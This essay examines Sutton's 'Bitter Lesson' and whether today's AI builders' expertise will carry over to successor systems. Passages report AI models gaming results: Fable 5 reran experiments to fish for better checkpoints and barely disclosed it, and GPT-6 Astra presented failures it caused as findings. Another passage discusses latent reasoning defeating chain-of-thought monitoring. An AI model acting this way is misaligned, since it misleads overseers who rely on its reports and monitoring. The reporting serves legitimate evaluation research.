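Sutton's argument starts from the price of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades. He says most researchers nevertheless work as if their computers will stay the same. On a fixed computer, building in what people know about the subject is one of the few ways to improve a program. This helps at first, and researchers enjoy doing it. Later the gains level off, and the built-in knowledge makes the program too complicated to take full advantage of general methods. By then much more computation is available, and the program is overtaken by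 one based on search or learning, the two kinds of method that he thinks can use almost any amount of computation.

Sutton argues that knowledge and computation conflict in practice because researchers have limited time and become attached to the approach they have invested in. He doesn't claim that the two are incompatible.

Computing power can change a lot during one project. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, estimated that the computation used to train milestone systems doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every 6 months afterwards. Over a three-year project, that is the difference between these two increases:

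2^(36/20) = 3.5 times

2^(36/6) = 64 times

Before 2010, the amount of computation used to train AI systems grew roughly as fast as chips improved. It grew much faster afterward, which made planning around a fixed computer a much bigger mistake. Cheaper computation can't fully explain the faster growth, so developers must also have spent far more on training.

Sutton argues in "The Bitter Lesson" that general methods have repeatedly beaten built-in knowledge, and that they won because computation grew. He advises researchers to build in only methods that can make discoveries, and to leave out what people have already discovered. A reader can accept the history without accepting his explanation or advice. Statistical methods won in computational linguistics, for example, but DARPA's regular tests and new collections of text may have mattered more than faster computers.

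The advice also depends on the deadline. A company that needed to label photographs in 2010 was right to use hand-designed features, because even Sutton says that built-in knowledge helps in the short term.

### A test of the history in computer vision

Yousefi and Collins (2024), in *Learning the Bitter Lesson*, checked whether vision researchers had moved in the direction the essay describes. They took about 200 papers a year from CVPR, the leading vision conference, from 2005 to 2024. Three language models scored each paper's title and abstract from 0 to 10 on five questions, such as how far the work relied on learning instead of engineering. Scores for learning and for methods that improve with more computation rose over the period, most sharply between 2015 and 2020, but scores for search did not rise.

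The result for search is hard to interpret. The instructions counted gradient descent, the procedure that trains nearly all neural networks, as a kind of search, so the scores should have risen with deep learning. Abstracts may not mention gradient descent, though. No human expert checked the scores. The study also measures what researchers chose to work on, which could reflect fashion as well as results. Papers with higher total scores tended to attract more citations, but the scores explained at most 17% of the variation in citations (in 2015), and less than 10% in every year outside 2015–2017.

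### How much progress came from computation

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) tested something closer to the causal claim by comparing the performance of systems in five fields with the computing power each system used.

| Field | Effect of ten times the computing power | Variation explained | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88% | 31 |
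| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% | 104 |
| Three-day weather forecasts | Error 0.33°F smaller | 94% | 22 |
| Protein folding | 6.7 more points out of 100 | 87% | 5 |
| Oil drilling at BP | Success rate 43 percentage points higher | 85% | 33 |

Each tenfold increase in computing power brought roughly the same gain, so 726 more points in chess took a thousand times the computing power. If chips stop getting cheaper, each further gain of the same size will cost about ten times as much as the last.

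The percentages probably exaggerate the role of computation. Programmers were improving their algorithms over the same years, and a comparison that includes only computing power attributes some of those gains to computation. Thompson and colleagues themselves cite a study which found that modern chess software would have reached Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1994 PC. They reply that experiments in each field have shown that more computation improves results, which is true but doesn't establish how much of the improvement was due to computation.

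Language models allow better tests because researchers can retrain old designs. An earlier study had estimated that new algorithms developed between 2012 and 2023 let developers get the same result with 1/22,000 of the computation. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which algorithms were responsible. They removed improvements from a small transformer one at a time and found that most had reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. They also compared transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of recurrent network. Multiplying all the separate gains gave a factor of 21.7, but the improvements together gave a factor of only 7.9.

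Size made a large difference to one of them. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from about 8 times at a low level of accuracy to 29 times at a higher one. Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to the training budgets of 2023:

352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

The 352 comes from replacing LSTMs with transformers, and the 3.7 from a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. The 2.6 combines all the other changes counted. On these figures, most of what looked like steady algorithmic progress came from two changes that helped because developers kept training larger models.

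Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that the extrapolation extends about five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments, and that the benefit of size might itself change with size. Even so, the direct comparison between small networks is good evidence that an algorithm's value can depend on how much computation it is given. More computation alone would not have produced the transformer, which people still had to invent.

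In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied 809 finished models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They attribute 80–90% of the best models' performance on a broad knowledge test to training computation, which rose almost 5,000-fold at the frontier. Algorithms known to the whole industry made training only 7.5 times as efficient over the period. Among all 809 models, however, computation explained only about a third of the differences in performance. They calculated computation from each model's size and amount of training text, so their figures leave out most of the reinforcement learning behind many later gains.

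These studies support the causal claim better than the historical one. They compare computation with everything else developers did, and hardly any of that was building in grammar or facts about the world. A better optimizer, for instance, is also part of a general method. So even if every figure is right, the studies don't show whether built-in knowledge held a program back.

### Brooks on where the ingenuity went

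The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to the essay within about a week with *A Better Lesson*, which argued that people still put a great deal of ingenuity into successful systems, but in different places. People designed convolutional networks to recognize an object wherever it appears in a picture, and chose the training procedure. Brooks gave the example of a network that mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a speed limit sign. People know that stop signs are red, but a camera's pixels have a complicated relationship to an object's real colour. In his view, collecting and labelling enough pictures for a network to learn that stop signs are red is just another way of building the knowledge in.

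Later work counts against part of Brooks's argument. He expected the cost to rise by many orders of magnitude if a network had to learn what convolution builds in. But the following year, vision transformers learned much of it from about ten times the usual number of images.

His point about data has held up better. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han trained small models on combinations of the best-known public designs and text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12.0 times as efficient, and better designs 3.7 times. Millidge had argued much the same in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), but saw signs that new algorithms were starting to contribute more. Patel and Han caution that larger models may depend less on careful filtering, and that the main value of new designs may have been to make very large training runs possible.

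Brooks is right that human work did not disappear, but much of it no longer required the people whose knowledge had gone into the older systems. Online workers with no knowledge of vision research labelled ImageNet, and one newer way to filter text is to train a program to predict which pages will improve a model.

### Scarce data and suitable chips

Max Welling, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, also replied in 2019. He argued that data alone can be enough when they are plentiful, but that people have to fill the gaps with what they know when data are scarce. Go was an easy case because a program can generate as many games as it needs from the rules, whereas a self-driving car will always meet situations that its training data lack. The success of convolutional networks on small sets of medical scans supports his argument.

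Sutton could answer that data, like computation, tend to become more plentiful, and that a model trained on one subject can help with another, as training on ImageNet helped R-CNN. This answer works only where related data exist, and it doesn't help someone who needs a working system before those data exist.

It can also be unclear what counts as built-in knowledge. Brown University's *The flavor of the bittersweet lesson for computer vision* (2026) disputes a claim that 3D models of a scene are a hand-crafted device that learning will make unnecessary. It argues that 3D shape is a physical property that people can measure, for example with a CT scanner. It also notes that some systems learned to generate 3D objects from fewer than a million examples, while image generators train on billions of pictures. The comparison is loose, since one 3D object contains more information than one picture.

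Sara Hooker's 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery* argues that a research idea often succeeds because it suits the chips and software of its day, rather than on merit. Neural networks mostly multiply large matrices, which was slow on ordinary processors but fast on graphics cards built for games. Other ideas, such as Hinton's capsule networks, suited those cards badly. Brooks had earlier worried that companies were designing chips around particular networks and would need new hardware for each new problem.

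Sutton could reply that a method has to run on real computers to benefit from them. But if Hooker is right, "general methods that use more computation" is too broad a description of the winning methods, because some equally general methods lost. In chess, for example, Stockfish adopted a learned evaluation only once a network could run fast enough on an ordinary processor. An expert's skill may therefore depend on a particular generation of chips and lose its value when the chips change.

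### Knowing less about proteins while still specializing in them

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) accept the bitter lesson but argue that it does not doom specialized systems. As computation grows, they write, a builder will need to know less about proteins to predict how they fold, but the system will still benefit from concentrating on proteins. Their main example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein program. With limited resources, a system that devotes them all to one task should beat one that divides them among many.

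However, specialization doesn't always produce better results. GPT-4 outperformed BloombergGPT on financial tests, but it was also much larger, and the argument holds best between systems with similar resources.

### How well each case fits

| Case | Fit with the bitter lesson | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Go | Very good | Self-play beat a program that also used human games |
| Language processing after 2013 | Very good | Large general models replaced the hand-built stages |
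| Computer vision | Good | Learned features won, with convolution built in |
| Speech recognition | Good in the long run | Each new method relied less on linguists' rules |
| Prompting | Good for many techniques | Training made hand-written reasoning steps unnecessary |
| Computational linguistics | Partial | Data and regular tests may have mattered more than computation |
| Chess | Partial | Search won early, but hand-written evaluation lasted until 2020 |
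| Expert systems | Poor | No general method beat them |

Sutton's essay oversimplifies some of the history. He writes that statistical methods won out over human knowledge in the 1970s speech competition, but Harpy's success there was better evidence for search than for statistics. Statistical methods took over in the 1980s.

On vision, Sutton writes that researchers have discarded all the early methods. Efros (2023), in a set of lecture slides titled *Engineering AI vs. Science AI*, estimated that deep learning had made 80% of pre-2013 vision papers obsolete. That is a rough impression from a researcher who had spent 25 years urging his colleagues to focus on data, but unlike Sutton's claim, it allows for exceptions such as SIFT and camera geometry.

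Deep Blue is Sutton's first example, and its search benefited enormously from computation. When its engineers planned the hardware, they expected each tenfold increase in speed to add about 200 Elo points. But the machine also relied on a great deal of hand-written chess knowledge, and the gains from such knowledge did not clearly level off. Stockfish kept improving with a hand-written evaluation until 2020, and that evaluation was then used to help train the one that replaced it.

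Sutton's essay doesn't mention expert systems. They resemble the cases he does discuss, because people built in a great deal of knowledge and then found the result hard to extend. But companies gave up on them because they were hard to maintain and fell short of expectations. Language models now answer many of the questions that MYCIN's successors were meant to handle, which a defender of the lesson could cite as support. But that happened some thirty years after the slump, so it can't explain why rule writers lost their jobs in 1990.

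### Which expertise the lesson devalues

The bitter lesson is mainly about subject knowledge that people build into a program. It gives a linguist or a chess master good reason to doubt that their knowledge will keep improving such programs. The lesson also applies a little to prompting, because people add worked examples and elaborate scaffolds by hand too.

Sutton says much less about skill in search and learning, which seems to matter a good deal. Mertens and colleagues found that, after allowing for release date and developer, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency used computation about 41 times as effectively as those at the 10th. Some of that gap exists because the models were built for different purposes, but much of it probably comes from choices that experienced builders make better than others.

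The essay also doesn't help experts choose between two general methods. LSTMs and transformers, for example, both learn from data and improve with more computation. Gundlach and colleagues warn that an important new method may look unimpressive, or even worse than the old one, in small experiments. An expert without access to large computers could therefore follow Sutton's advice and still choose the wrong method. By 2025, Sutton himself had come to doubt that large language models were the right method.

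## Whether today's frontier builders' knowledge will carry over to successor systems

In September 2025 Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that large language models imitate what people say, have no goals in the outside world and stop learning after release. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would be another case of the bitter lesson. If he is right, frontier builders are in much the same position as the speech researchers Moore polled in 2003, who knew their method thoroughly and mostly expected it to last.

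### What frontier builders know

Much of the work on a language model happens before training starts. Builders collect text, remove duplicates and junk, and decide how much code, mathematics and ordinary prose to include.

Keeping a large training run going is a separate skill. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips. In one 54-day period, 419 unexpected failures interrupted the run, about one every three hours, and most came from faulty hardware. Few people outside the largest companies have practiced this.

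Builders also use scaling laws, formulas that predict how good a model will be before anyone pays to train it. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this one:

*L* = 1.69 + 406.4/*N*^0.34 + 410.7/*D*^0.28

*L* is the model's average error in predicting text, *N* is the number of adjustable weights, and *D* is the number of tokens in the training text. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion weights and 300 billion tokens. Its successor, Chinchilla, had a quarter of the weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, and took about the same amount of computation:

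Gopher: 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 = 1.993

Chinchilla: 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.936

Chinchilla also did better on most tests. In 2020 OpenAI researchers had advised using most of any extra computation to train bigger models. That advice lasted about two years, even though there was no paradigm shift in that time.

Reinforcement learning requires a feel for which problems to train on. DeepSeek's method of reinforcing successful attempts compares each attempt's reward *r* with the average for all attempts at the same problem:

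advantage = (*r* − average) / standard deviation

If three of a model's ten attempts at a problem are right, the average score is 0.3 and the standard deviation is 0.46. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of 0.7/0.46 = 1.5, and each wrong one gets −0.3/0.46 = −0.65. If the attempts are all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Builders therefore look for problems of medium difficulty, and they also need graders that a model can't fool.

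The last skills on the list are evaluation and interpretability, which is the study of what happens inside a model. One interpretability tool, the sparse autoencoder, rewrites the thousands of numbers in a layer as a short list of active features, such as one that responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers have to train a new autoencoder for each model, so the findings from each one go out of date quickly. The techniques may last longer. In 2024 Gonçalo Paulo, Thomas Marshall and Nora Belrose tried several interpretability techniques designed for transformers on two recent kinds of recurrent network, and most of the techniques worked.

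### Who came through the last two shifts

Frontier builders have already been through one change of network design. In 2015 Rafal Jozefowicz, Wojciech Zaremba and Ilya Sutskever tested more than ten thousand designs for recurrent networks, which read text one word at a time. One of their findings was that changing one starting value made the LSTM, the most popular design, work noticeably better. Two years later Google researchers published the transformer, and few builders of language models still needed to know this.

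Sutskever kept a leading role as methods changed. He helped build AlexNet in 2012 and a recurrent translation system in 2014, and he was OpenAI's chief scientist when it built its GPT models. His colleague Alec Radford trained an LSTM on 82 million Amazon reviews in 2017, then led the work on the first GPT, a transformer, the following year. Radford's team had direct evidence for switching, because an LSTM they tried in the same setup scored 5.6 points lower on average.

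Some techniques also survived the move from recurrent networks to transformers. Builders had developed attention for recurrent networks, and the transformer kept it but dropped the recurrence. Early in 2017, Noam Shazeer and colleagues put a "mixture of experts" between LSTM layers, so that only a few parts of a very large network processed each word. Shazeer later co-invented the transformer, and builders added the mixture of experts to it. DeepSeek-V3, which uses this technique, has 671 billion weights but uses 37 billion for each token.

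The shift to training models to reason, which began in 2024, preserved even more of builders' existing knowledge. DeepSeek started from a model it had already trained on text, and reinforcement learning raised that model's accuracy on a mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71.0%. The same kind of training got a much smaller model to only 47.0%, but training the smaller model on the larger one's written solutions instead got it to 72.6%. So skill at building a good base model became, if anything, more useful.

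The shift also made older skills useful again. Jakub Pachocki, now OpenAI's chief scientist, had led its project to play the video game Dota 2 by reinforcement learning. Noam Brown had built poker programs that played much better when they computed for longer before each move. Other knowledge did not carry over. DeepSeek tried tree search like AlphaGo's, and it also tried rewarding individual reasoning steps, which OpenAI researchers had found effective in 2023. It reported that neither worked well enough to keep.

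All these people became well known because they succeeded, so we can't tell from their careers how many of their colleagues fell behind. But their careers do show that deep knowledge of one design need not stop someone from adopting the next. Neural networks, gradient descent and large collections of human text also remained in use through both shifts, so a successor that dropped one of these would be a harder test of whether expertise carries over.

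### Larger versions of present methods

The simplest possibility is that successor systems will be built with the same methods as today's. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model, credits years of research and heavy investment in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, all of which were familiar in 2024. It reports scores of 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player must discover by playing. The second result suggests that such models can learn from new experience, at least within a single session.

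Model designs can change even if builders continue with present methods. Latent Space describes GPT-6 Astra as "lightly looped". A looped network passes its intermediate results through the same layers more than once, which lets it do more computation before it writes anything. This could matter a lot to safety researchers, many of whom look for signs of bad intentions in the reasoning a model writes out. In July 2025 Tomek Korbak and some forty co-authors, several of them from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, warned that models that reason without words could make such monitoring useless. Builders might hardly notice the change, even if safety researchers lost their main tool.

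### Continual learning from experience

Today's models have fixed weights after release. A model can use the current conversation, and its developers may give it notes from earlier ones, but it doesn't keep improving through practice as a new employee would. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Sutton proposed in their 2025 paper *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that agents instead learn from one stream of experience lasting months or years. The agents' rewards would come from effects in the world, such as a user's sleep or exam results, so people would no longer have to judge each answer in advance.

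The standard method updates a value *V*, the agent's estimate of how much reward will follow from a situation:

new *V* = *V* + α(*r* + γ*V*′ − *V*)

Here *r* is the reward just received, *V*′ is the value of the next situation, γ discounts later rewards and α sets the speed of learning. Suppose a tutoring agent values its present lesson plan at 0.50. It tries a new exercise and gets no immediate reward, but the student reaches a stage that the agent values at 0.80. With γ at 0.9 and α at 0.1, the agent raises the plan's value to 0.50 + 0.1 × (0 + 0.9 × 0.80 − 0.50) = 0.522 after one lesson, without waiting for the final exam.

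Knowledge of reinforcement learning would become more valuable under this design. Preparing a fixed collection of text would matter less. Testing a model once before release would also matter less, because the results would not describe the system a month later. Builders would also have to solve catastrophic forgetting, in which a network that learns something new overwrites what it learned before.

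Silver and Sutton cite AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that started with about 100,000 human-written formal proofs and generated 100 million more through its own practice. It is a good example of both learning from experience and how useful human data can be at the start. DeepSeek's reasoning model followed a similar path. Neither result is evidence that systems can learn subjects without fixed rules by starting without human examples, as AlphaGo Zero did in Go.

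The safety researcher Paul Christiano argued in November 2026 that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could have abilities that left people little chance of competing with it, according to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). If he is right, experience of the outside world might not be essential, and developers could reach very capable systems with methods much closer to those they use now.

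### World models

Yann LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and founded a company, Advanced Machine Intelligence, to build systems that learn how the physical world behaves. He thinks predicting the next word is the wrong foundation for this, and that predicting every pixel of a video wastes effort on unpredictable details, such as the movement of leaves.

His preferred design has an encoder *E*, which turns a scene *x* into a list of numbers, and a predictor *P*, which estimates the numbers for the scene *y* that follows an action *a*. Training reduces the distance between the two:

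‖*P*(*E*(*x*), *a*) − *E*(*y*)‖

To plan, the system imagines several actions and chooses the one whose predicted result is closest to its goal. If the encoder turns a picture of the goal into (0.9, 0.2), and the predictor gives (0.8, 0.2) for gripping a cup and (0.5, 0.6) for pushing it, the distances are 0.10 and 0.57, so the robot grips the cup. During training, an encoder could make the distance zero without learning anything by giving every scene the same numbers, so builders need special techniques to prevent this. Vision researchers know more about these techniques than most people who train language models.

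In 2025 Meta published V-JEPA 2, a world model. It learned from over a million hours of video and then from about 62 hours of robot recordings, and it could pick up and move objects in laboratories it had never seen. It used robot data efficiently, but it is still a long way from doing what language models do. If world models did replace language models, the numbers in today's scaling laws and skill at reading a model's written reasoning would lose their value. Experience with large training runs would still help, and so might knowledge of transformers, which V-JEPA 2 also uses.

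### Brain-like systems

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, expects the biggest break from current methods. In two 2025 essays, *Foom & Doom*, he argued that language models will not reach human-level general intelligence, but that a different, fairly simple learning algorithm like the one in the human cortex eventually will. He divides the brain into a part that learns almost everything during a person's life and an older part, including the brainstem, that supplies innate drives such as hunger and the wish for company. A brain-like AI would have a learning algorithm in place of the first part and a reward function written by programmers in place of the second.

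Byrnes thinks a brain-like system might need far less computation than today's frontier models, so a small group could build it. Nearly everything on the builders' list would then lose value, including the ability to run 16,000 chips at once. He also argues that language models behave fairly well mainly because they imitate people, and that a brain-like system would lack this advantage. If so, years of observing well-behaved chatbots would prepare builders poorly for it, and their knowledge of how models exploit badly designed rewards would be much more relevant.

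The best evidence for his view is the brain, since a child learns to speak from a tiny fraction of the words in a language model's training data. But nobody has found the algorithm the brain uses, so we can't compare it with a language model.

The table gives rough judgements of how much present knowledge would be useful for each successor, if its supporters describe it correctly.

| What builders know | Larger present-style models | Learning from experience | World models | Brain-like systems |
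|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing data | Most | Some | Some | Little |
| Running large training jobs | Most | Some | Most | Little |
| Scaling laws | Most | How to fit them | How to fit them | Little |
| Reinforcement learning | Most | Most | Some | Some |
| Evaluation | Most | Some | Some | Some |
| Model internals | Most, unless reasoning leaves fewer traces | Some | Some | Little |

Successor systems could also be additions to language models, as reinforcement learning was. The losses would then be smaller than the last three columns suggest.

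### Continuity in building, a possible break in safety

Christiano made the classic case for continuity in a 2016 essay on prosaic AI alignment. He argued that developers might reach human-level AI by scaling up techniques like those they already had, without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence. He thought researchers should prepare for that possibility, partly because it gave them something definite to study and partly because such AI could arrive with little warning. This was a minority view at the time among people who worried about advanced AI, but it has held up well, since the transformer, though new, didn't depend on a new theory of intelligence.

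By November 2026 Christiano was much less confident about how far present safety methods would reach. As Patel summarizes his position, fixing flawed rewards and building better graders should help for the next few generations of models, but no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. Christiano hopes AI systems themselves will find the solution while progress is accelerating. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that he put the chance of a disastrous outcome at 50% if developers press ahead as fast as they can. Christiano had recently joined OpenAI's board, but he was speaking for himself, and his pessimism about current methods doesn't obviously serve the company's interests.

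Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in 2022 that this kind of failure was likely. He expected that at some point an AI system's abilities would begin to generalize much more widely, but the methods that had kept it well behaved would not. He called this the "sharp left turn". His main analogy was human evolution, in which natural selection favoured people who had more descendants, but people invented contraception once they were clever enough.

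His argument applies even without a new paradigm. A builder could understand every step of training a more capable model and still wrongly expect results from last year's safety tests to mean what they did for earlier models.

Quintin Pope replied in 2023 that the analogy between evolution and AI training is weak. Evolution shaped the genes that build a brain but did not train the brain on what it learns during a lifetime, whereas developers train a model's behaviour directly. Pope also attributed humanity's rapid progress to culture, which let each generation keep what the last had learned. AI developers already save what a model learns, so they shouldn't expect a similar jump from that source. His reply undermines the evolutionary evidence for a sudden failure, but not the simpler worry that methods tested on weaker systems might stop working on stronger ones.

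Sutskever also expects the methods for building models to change sharply. He left OpenAI in 2024 to found Safe Superintelligence, and in November 2025 he told Patel that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that the field was returning to an age of research. He thought current methods would bring some further progress and then stall. His main reason was that models generalize far worse than people. He compared them to a student who practises for programming contests for 10,000 hours and wins them all, but has a less successful career than a student who practises for only 100 hours and has more general talent.

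Sutskever's company depends on finding something better than present methods, so he has a stake in this forecast, as OpenAI has in the opposite one. Models have also improved a great deal since he made it, and the ARC-AGI-3 result is in an area he might have expected to be difficult. But he predicted that present methods would keep improving for a while, so one more year of improvement can't refute him. He has recognized new methods early, which supports his forecast, but his own skills have survived each change, which is evidence that expertise carries over.

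### When AI systems do the builders' work

Even without a new paradigm, builders' knowledge could also lose its market value if AI systems take over their work. According to Latent Space, Pachocki called GPT-6 Astra the automated AI research intern he had wanted.

Judgement about which experiment to run next seems unlikely to lose its value early. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested this judgement in *TasteVal* with eight research tasks, such as choosing training data or fine-tuning a model. The person or model being tested described each experiment in words, and the same coding agent always ran it on a single chip, so programming skill made little difference. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of chip time.

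Twenty-four experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford were recruited and paid to read up on the subject first. At least two experts attempted each task, without AI help in designing experiments, and the best attempt became the standard for that task. If that expert took 40 hours of chip time to reach a result that a model reached in 20, the model scored 2. A model's overall score is the geometric mean of its task scores, so scores of 4 and 1 on two tasks would give √(4 × 1) = 2.

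Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because there were few tasks. But the comparison favoured the experts, because it set the model's average over several runs against the best human attempt. A run with Opus 5.5 cost about $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

The trend is harder to interpret. Since December 2025, the best models' efficiency, meaning how soon they reach an expert's result, has doubled about every three months. Progress beyond that result has been much slower, with the quality of the models' final results doubling only every 14.6 months and no sign of speeding up.

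Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model check 540 of the models' submissions for originality, and it found none with a component new to the literature. The experts' submissions had none either, so this result doesn't prove that models lack creativity. About 72% of the experts' submissions combined published techniques, and 20% only tuned a known recipe. Forty hours on one chip may be too little time for anyone to invent something.

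Experts did keep one clear advantage in judging which improvements were real. The strongest of them first measured how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random starting point. Relying on a single run is the same mistake as trusting the luckiest of Domingos's 1,000 investment funds, and avoiding it was among the most durable skills in the historical cases.

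The weakness was more serious when models had to produce something new. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Owen and Bye describe giving two models 3,000 hours of chip time each to invent a training method. They compared the results with a method from a recent paper that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of that paper's improvement, after an adjustment for its slower training. Fable 5 achieved none. Both reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score. In its notes, Fable 5 described this as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but it mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up.

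Two newer models, which had probably seen the paper in training, still failed to match it, so having the idea was not the only difficulty. The comparison covers only one method. Owen and Bye add that models from a year earlier would have done far worse.

The research institute Epoch AI also tested models on its own staff's work, including planning research and designing graphics. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the best two, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, and that Epoch would have sent all of their work back for revision. In one pilot experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing such a small token budget that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A month later, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026)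 tested six models, including the two newest, and none met the standard for employees.

Epoch's staff study AI systems but don't train frontier models, so their work only partly resembles a builder's. Still, these results are compatible with *TasteVal*. Models outperformed experts when someone else had set the goal and supplied a reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of their tasks, the score of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. Models did worst when they had to notice that their own result was wrong.

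Builders' skill at evaluation will probably outlast their skill at tuning, at least for a time. But models can quickly take over a task once they are good enough at it. Epoch had to remove basic chart-making from its test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that job.

People working with AI are getting faster too. In METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with the older Opus 4.6, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. Both groups had AI help, so the figure compares the two models and doesn't show how either group would have done without it.

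Forecasters disagree about how soon AI will take over the remaining human work. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, relied most on METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. They infer that AI alone had multiplied the pace by about 1.7. They now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as AI good enough that a company would rather keep its AI researchers and fire all its human ones than employ the best human researchers without AI.

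METR's estimate is uncertain, since METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3. Lifland and colleagues also published quickly and warned of possible errors. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a pace this fast by November was below 4% under even their most aggressive model. They revised their forecast promptly, but the size of the revision is a reason not to rely too heavily on the new dates.

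Ege Erdil, another forecaster, expects full automation much later, with a median date of 2040. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that Erdil gives about a 20% chance to an acceleration that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Lifland's co-authors, puts it above 50%.

If Erdil's median date is right, people have time to lead at least one more paradigm shift, and the past cases are a reasonable guide to what they would have to relearn. If Kokotajlo is right, AI systems may design the successor to language models. Human builders would then have to learn about it with little of the hands-on practice that made them experts on language models.

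## How far the past cases should lower trust in builders' views of successor systems

Frontier builders know more than almost anyone about today's language models. The past cases suggest trusting them less about the systems that come next, for these reasons:

1. When a field of AI changed its dominant method, much of what people had learned by building with the old method stopped being useful.
2. Developers may build successor systems with a method that differs just as much from today's.
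3. A builder's opinion deserves extra weight only as far as the builder's knowledge applies to the question.
4. So hands-on experience gives builders less authority about successor systems than about current ones.

The conclusion compares builders' authority on two subjects. It doesn't imply that they are wrong about successors, or that anyone else knows better.

Byrnes comes close to this argument in *Foom & Doom 1*, the first of his two 2025 essays, though he aims it mainly at safety researchers. He thinks probably more than 95% of people working on AI safety and governance see language models as on a smooth path to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He finds that many agree methods might change when asked directly, but answer every other question as if methods won't. Similarly, in *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of interviews from 2023 and early 2024, many of the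 researchers expected the first human-level AI to be a larger language model with some additions, and fewer thought it would take bigger breakthroughs.

Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor go further in their December 2024 essay *Is AI Progress Slowing Down?* They want journalists and policymakers to stop deferring altogether to industry insiders about AI's future. Their reasons concern information, skill and incentives, so they would apply even if language models were never replaced.

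The philosopher Dan Williams is more favourable to insiders. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), he argues that people who expect superintelligence soon, many of them in or near the industry, have so far forecast AI's abilities better than many of their critics.

### Which past experts resemble today's builders

Many of the displaced experts were linguists or chess masters, but others practised general methods, as frontier builders do. They included speech engineers who modelled sounds with bell curves, translation engineers who tuned phrase tables and vision researchers who designed convolutional layers. Excluding the domain specialists therefore leaves less evidence but does not reverse the conclusion.

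A more serious problem is that the cases mostly show which knowledge stayed useful for building systems, and predicting what systems will do is a different skill. An engineer whose phrase tables were obsolete by 2018 might still have had a good idea of how well machines would soon translate.

The evidence about prediction is mixed. The speech researchers Moore polled in 2003 and the language researchers surveyed in 2022 were poor judges of which methods would last. But Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* describes a 2016 survey in which 352 AI experts estimated when AI would manage particular tasks, such as writing a high school history essay. Their estimates held up well, even though the transformer did not yet exist. Only one outcome fell outside their 90% confidence intervals, because AI had not beaten people at the video game Angry Birds as soon as they expected. Asterisk's writer was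 much less impressed by a second survey, in 2022. The 2016 results still suggest that experts can sometimes foresee what AI will do without knowing how people will build it.

Some builders of an old method went on to build the new one, as Girshick and Sutskever did. Their careers are a good reason to listen to such people once they have worked with the new method, but a weaker reason to believe what they say about it beforehand. It therefore helps to ask whether a speaker has built anything like the successor. LeCun, for example, has worked on world models for years, unlike most people who train language models.

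### How likely another shift is, and how disruptive

In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb for things with no known lifespan, to estimate how soon transformer language models might be replaced. He dates them to 2017, nine years before he was writing. Under the rule, something that has lasted nine years has an even chance of lasting nine more, and the chance of a replacement within three years is 3/(9 + 3), or 25%. For a change as big as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25% in about five years.

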